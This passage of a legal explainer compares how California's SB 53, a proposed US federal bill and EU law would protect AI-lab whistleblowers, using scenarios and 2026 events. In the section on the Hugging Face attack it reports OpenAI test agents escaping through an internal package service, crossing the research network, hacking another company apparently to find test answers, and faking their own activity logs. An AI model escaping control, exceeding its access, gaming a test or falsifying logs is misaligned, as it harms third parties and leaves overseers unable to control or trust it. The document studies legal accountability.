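The critics are probably right that the casualty threshold deters some reports, but California's other conditions may matter more. Someone who fears that a model could help make a biological weapon will usually fear more than 50 casualties, and needs only reasonable cause to believe it. But the law also covers only certain kinds of conduct and requires a single incident, which excludes whole categories of harm, however strong the evidence. The proposed federal test has neither limit, though employees would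 have to act before any court had applied it to AI.

### A weapons risk that might kill 40 people

Suppose a tester finds that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and estimates that an attack might kill 40 people. California's casualty threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, and an attack that killed 40 people would very likely seriously injure at least 11 more. A covered employee who could explain that estimate would probably be protected. If they expected no more than 50 deaths and serious injuries and less than $1 billion in damage, they would need to find a violation of SB 53 instead, such as the company skipping a test that its framework required.

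Under the federal bill, 40 deaths would clearly be a substantial danger. Any dispute would be about how likely and imminent the attack was, and whether the company had responded appropriately. In the EU, the report would count if the provider had failed to assess or mitigate the risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists chemical and biological weapons among the systemic risks that providers should assess, so a company would have difficulty arguing that it had no reason to consider them.

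### A false claim about safety testing

Suppose a company announces that it tested a model thoroughly for catastrophic risks when it had cancelled half the tests. This is the easiest case in California, because SB 53 bans such statements and any employee may report a violation. If the claim concerned another kind of safety, SB 53's ban would not apply, but the statement might still break the state's older law on unfair business practices.

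The state has used that older law itself. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were strictly controlled, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The complaint's first page cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. These are still allegations, but an employee who had reported the same facts could have pointed to the same laws.

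The federal bill would probably cover the report too. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive claims about the safety of their AI systems, so a false claim could violate federal law. In the EU, if the company had skipped tests that Article 55 requires, the employee could report both the breach and the attempt to conceal it. If the company had met its legal duties but exaggerated what it had done beyond them, the employee would probably have to rely on consumer law.

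### A model that escapes and attacks another company

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 began with a test of how well several of OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. According to KQED, the models got out through an internal service that fetched software packages, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers.

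Mission Local reported that an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This seems right for the three kinds of incident that require actual harm, since there were no known deaths or injuries and no sign of $1 billion in damage. It is less clear whether the attack counts under the law's deception category. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to provoke deception against the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking, although KQED reported that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. Later in August, after the official's statement, the research organisation METR reported that some of the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at monitoring, but it is unclear whether it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

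A covered employee could also have warned about a future escape. The models had evaded control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, and the law lists both kinds of conduct. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a similar escape could cause more than $1 billion in damage, perhaps by reaching a bank or a power company. This argument is plausible, but no court has tested it.

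The federal bill fits the case better. Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May. An employee who knew this and saw the tests continue could have reported a failure to respond to a likely and imminent danger. After the attack, they could also have reported a possible violation of federal law. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reported that 15 state attorneys general believed OpenAI may have broken state and federal consumer law.

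The EU scheme may not cover the employee's report, because at least one of the models was unreleased. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. But Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers to address systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. If any of the models were already on sale in the EU, the exclusion would not apply to those models, and the employee could report a failure of cybersecurity or risk management.

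### A child-safety concern about a chatbot

Finally, suppose an employee finds that a chatbot encourages distressed teenagers to harm themselves, and that managers have ignored several warnings. California's catastrophic-risk rules would almost certainly not cover this. The chatbot is not helping with a weapon, evading control or obviously committing a crime without human supervision. The harm also reaches one teenager at a time, so even hundreds of cases would not be a single incident. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) described lawsuits on behalf of teenagers and adults that included wrongful-death claims and alleged that OpenAI had ignored internal warnings about GPT-4o.

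The employee would need to identify a law the company had broken. One candidate is SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Any employee could report a violation, although it is unclear which general-purpose chatbots count as companion chatbots.

In the EU, the employee might argue that the provider had failed to mitigate a systemic risk to public health. The AI Act also bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities, if this distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot whose provider was merely careless about teenagers' safety might not fall under this ban, and the employee might do better to rely on consumer or product-safety law.

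The federal bill would probably protect this employee. Managers ignored repeated harm to teenagers, which looks like a failure to respond to a danger to public health, and the bill does not require the harm to come from a single incident. A chatbot inside a talking toy would be a harder case. The bill excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor, and a court would have to decide whether the toy was that kind of product.

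## Where can a report go, and what happens if the employer retaliates?

All three schemes let an employee take a protected report to a public authority or to someone inside the company with the power to act. Only the EU directive protects some people who go to the press. None of the three clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside safety evaluator. That gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to their contact with such evaluators.

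### Reporting to the AI Office

People who use the AI Office's tool can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold their names. According to the European Commission, officials can then ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox, and the person can answer while staying anonymous. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter because if an engineer reports that a company skipped a safety test, officials can ask which test and which model.

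According to Pingen (2026), *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days. Within fourteen working days it says whether it is competent to handle the case, meaning whether it supervises the company and the rules in question. It gives feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. A company could release the model in question before the office gives feedback.

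The Commission also runs an AI Act Complaint Tool for the general public, which an employee could easily choose by mistake. Complainants must give their identity and contact details, and the tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. An employee who used it to report skipped safety tests would therefore reveal their identity in a complaint that the office would not accept through that form.

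Before the Whistleblower Directive extended to AI Act reports in August 2026, confidentiality was the main safeguard. The EU AI Office promised certified encryption and limited the number of officials who could see a report. But if only four people knew about a cancelled test, their employer might guess who had reported it as soon as the office started asking questions. The Commission's page on the tool has no figures on how many people have used it or what their reports led to.

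### What the directive adds

If an employer finds out about a report and retaliates, Article 21 of the directive shifts the burden of proof. The employee has to show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, so the employee doesn't have to prove the manager's motive, and the employer must prove that it had justified reasons.

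Article 21 also protects people who break a confidentiality agreement, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. It does not excuse a crime committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account. Under Article 24, no contract, company policy or agreement to arbitrate future disputes can waive these rights. Member states set the penalties for retaliation, so they vary by country.

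### California's recipients

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Institute for Law & AI warns that SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority" and that the term may not include members of Congress.

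This list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their own incident reports there. California's older whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of law to that office, because it covers reports to any government agency. It does not protect them if they tell the office about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. An employee who is unsure whether a danger is illegal would do better to go to the Attorney General, who can receive both kinds of report. But the institute points out that California's government channels, unlike the EU tool, are not required to keep reports anonymous or confidential.

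Large frontier developers must give anyone who uses their anonymous internal channel a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. They must also share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused in a report. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning.

SB 53 requires only that the process be "reasonable" and doesn't specify who should run it. The institute worries that a company could let its own lawyers run it, whose duty is to the company, or an executive whose conduct might be the subject of a report. The law also doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, which may not be difficult if only a small safety team can use the channel.

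### What the Attorney General can do about a lawful danger

California protects some reports of dangers even when no law has been broken, but it is unclear what the state can do with them, so even an accurate report may lead to nothing. The institute finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless a law has been broken. The Attorney General could pass the report on, but the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

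The state's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack suggests one way around this. It relies partly on public nuisance doctrine, which lets the state ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the public, even if no specific safety rule forbids it. A court still has to decide whether that doctrine applies. The state sued after an attack had happened, and a judge might be less willing to act on a warning alone.

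In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The office also says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, an employee could help a great deal just by telling the office which documents to ask for.

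From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish information about the reports each year. This information need only be anonymised and aggregated, so the public may learn how many reports the office received but not what it did about them.

### Suing an employer in California

Under the section of California's Labor Code that FindLaw reproduces, an employee who sues must first show that their report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not have been the main one. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. That is a demanding standard for the company, but the employee's first step is harder than in the EU, where a court presumes the link between the report and the harm.

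Suppose a company dismisses a researcher two weeks after she reported a danger, citing a missed deadline. She could use the timing to link the dismissal to her report. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, perhaps that it had already decided to do so or had dismissed others for similar delays.

Employees can also ask for an injunction before trial, which might restore them to their jobs while the case continues. They must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, but the company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

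An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000 for each violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The institute is right that this fine is far too small to deter a large frontier developer, but a private lawsuit could cost the company much more, since some employees hold equity worth millions of dollars.

### The federal bill's route

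The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act lists more recipients than SB 53 does. Workers could report to the Attorney General, the appropriate regulatory official, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an investigation by Congress, the Justice Department or a regulatory or law enforcement agency.

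A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. Complaints to the department would follow the procedure and burdens of proof in the law that protects airline whistleblowers. Under those burdens, which are much the same as California's, the worker must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway.

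The bill borrows its complaint procedure from the airline law, which gives workers only 90 days to make the initial complaint to the department. The bill allows several years for a lawsuit, but it doesn't extend that 90-day deadline. A worker who spent four months negotiating a severance package after being dismissed, and only then complained, could lose the claim.

A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill does not define back pay. Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as equity, so the parties would probably argue about whether back pay includes shares the worker would have earned.

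Under the proposed US Act, no contract could waive a whistleblower's rights, and an employer could not force a worker into arbitration before they sought relief. SB 53 has no rule on arbitration, and federal arbitration law would probably override any that California passed. A California employee who accepted an arbitration clause when hired may therefore have to argue a retaliation case in private, and colleagues would learn little from the result.

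### Would any scheme have voided OpenAI's exit terms?

Each scheme would have voided or blocked part of OpenAI's 2024 agreement, which combined a lifelong ban on criticism with a threat to equity that people had already earned. OpenAI could not have used the agreement to stop a protected report to an authority. The federal bill fits the case best because it covers former employees and bans retaliation through "post-employment" terms. Cancelling a former researcher's equity because they had gone to a regulator would clearly violate it.

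SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. That ban should apply to an exit agreement presented to a current employee, but it is less clear whether it applies to threats made after the employee leaves. For employees in the EU, Article 24 of the Whistleblower Directive would make such an agreement ineffective against a report of a breach.

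The rest of the ban could have stayed in force under all three, because criticising OpenAI in a newspaper using public information is not a protected report. Nothing in SB 53 or the federal bill clearly stops another company from using a version of these terms with an exception for reports to the authorities.

### Warnings to the press and the public

Article 15 of the EU directive protects people who go public in two situations. In the first, they have already reported the breach to an authority, which did not take appropriate action by the deadline for feedback. In the second, they have reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting it to the authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

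An employee in Paris who told the AI Office that a company had hidden failed safety tests could therefore go to a newspaper if the office did nothing by the deadline. An employee who gave only a general warning that AI is advancing too fast would not qualify, because they would not be alleging a breach.

Neither American scheme has a similar rule. The institute notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent, and the federal bill's list of recipients omits journalists. The bill takes its danger test from the law for federal employees but leaves out that law's protection for disclosures to the press, which covered the Park Police chief.

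There is a reasonable case for sending people to the authorities first, because officials can check a claim before acting on it and a company cannot recover a secret once a newspaper has printed it. But if officials ignore a good report, an employee in California has no protected way to tell the public. The EU approach seems better because it usually gives the authority the first chance to act, but still protects employees who go public if the authority fails to do so.

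### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

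OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work requires. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. In a later statement, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

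The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). One of Koch's two co-authors is a former Google DeepMind researcher.

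In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, had kept his managers informed, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she could see because of earlier recruiting work. She said she had asked IT to remove her access, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

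On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

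If the three worked in California, their jobs probably made them covered employees under SB 53. But METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, and neither is a permitted recipient of reports under SB 53 or California's older statute. An employee who told METR about a catastrophic risk would not be protected for doing so, even if OpenAI had invited METR in.

The federal bill leaves more room for argument because it would protect reports to "another individual working for the employer" whom the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so an employee might argue that METR's staff fitted this description for that investigation. OpenAI could reply that an independent auditor does not work for the company it audits. The employee's argument would be much weaker for Redwood Research unless OpenAI had given it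 a similar role. In the EU, a company may appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, and a report to that body would count, but ordinary contact with an evaluator would not.

It is also unclear whether the researchers were reporting anything. They describe their outside contacts as part of their normal work, and answering an auditor's technical questions is not necessarily a report of a danger or a violation. Their legal position would be stronger if they had also raised a qualifying concern with managers and could show that it contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. A court would look at the company's written policies, what the three shared, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

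The lawmakers' letter gives a simpler example. Citing the New York Times, it says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. All three schemes allow reports to executives, so if a company punished employees for a warning like that, the dispute would be about whether the danger was serious enough or involved a violation of the law, not whom they had told.

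### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, took his concerns directly to the public in September 2026. He announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

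None of the three schemes would clearly protect those posts. Coxon criticised the companies' priorities and predicted where the technology would lead, but he didn't identify a particular breach of law. X is also not a permitted recipient under either American scheme. He was already leaving, so dismissal was not much of a threat, though a non-disparagement agreement could still have forbidden the criticism. Two Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with him had more to lose because they still worked there.

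An employee's protection can depend on where they speak. California's older statute protects employees who give evidence to a public body holding a hearing, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the evidence reveals a violation of law. A current employee in California might therefore be protected for describing a violation at a hearing but not on X. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon planned to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October, but it is unclear whether the statute extends to a hearing in another state.

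The council was also considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines or penalties that AI companies paid after a reported violation. None of the three schemes offers such a reward. A share of a large fine could make up for lost equity, but someone who warned of a danger that broke no law would get nothing, because there would be no fine to share.
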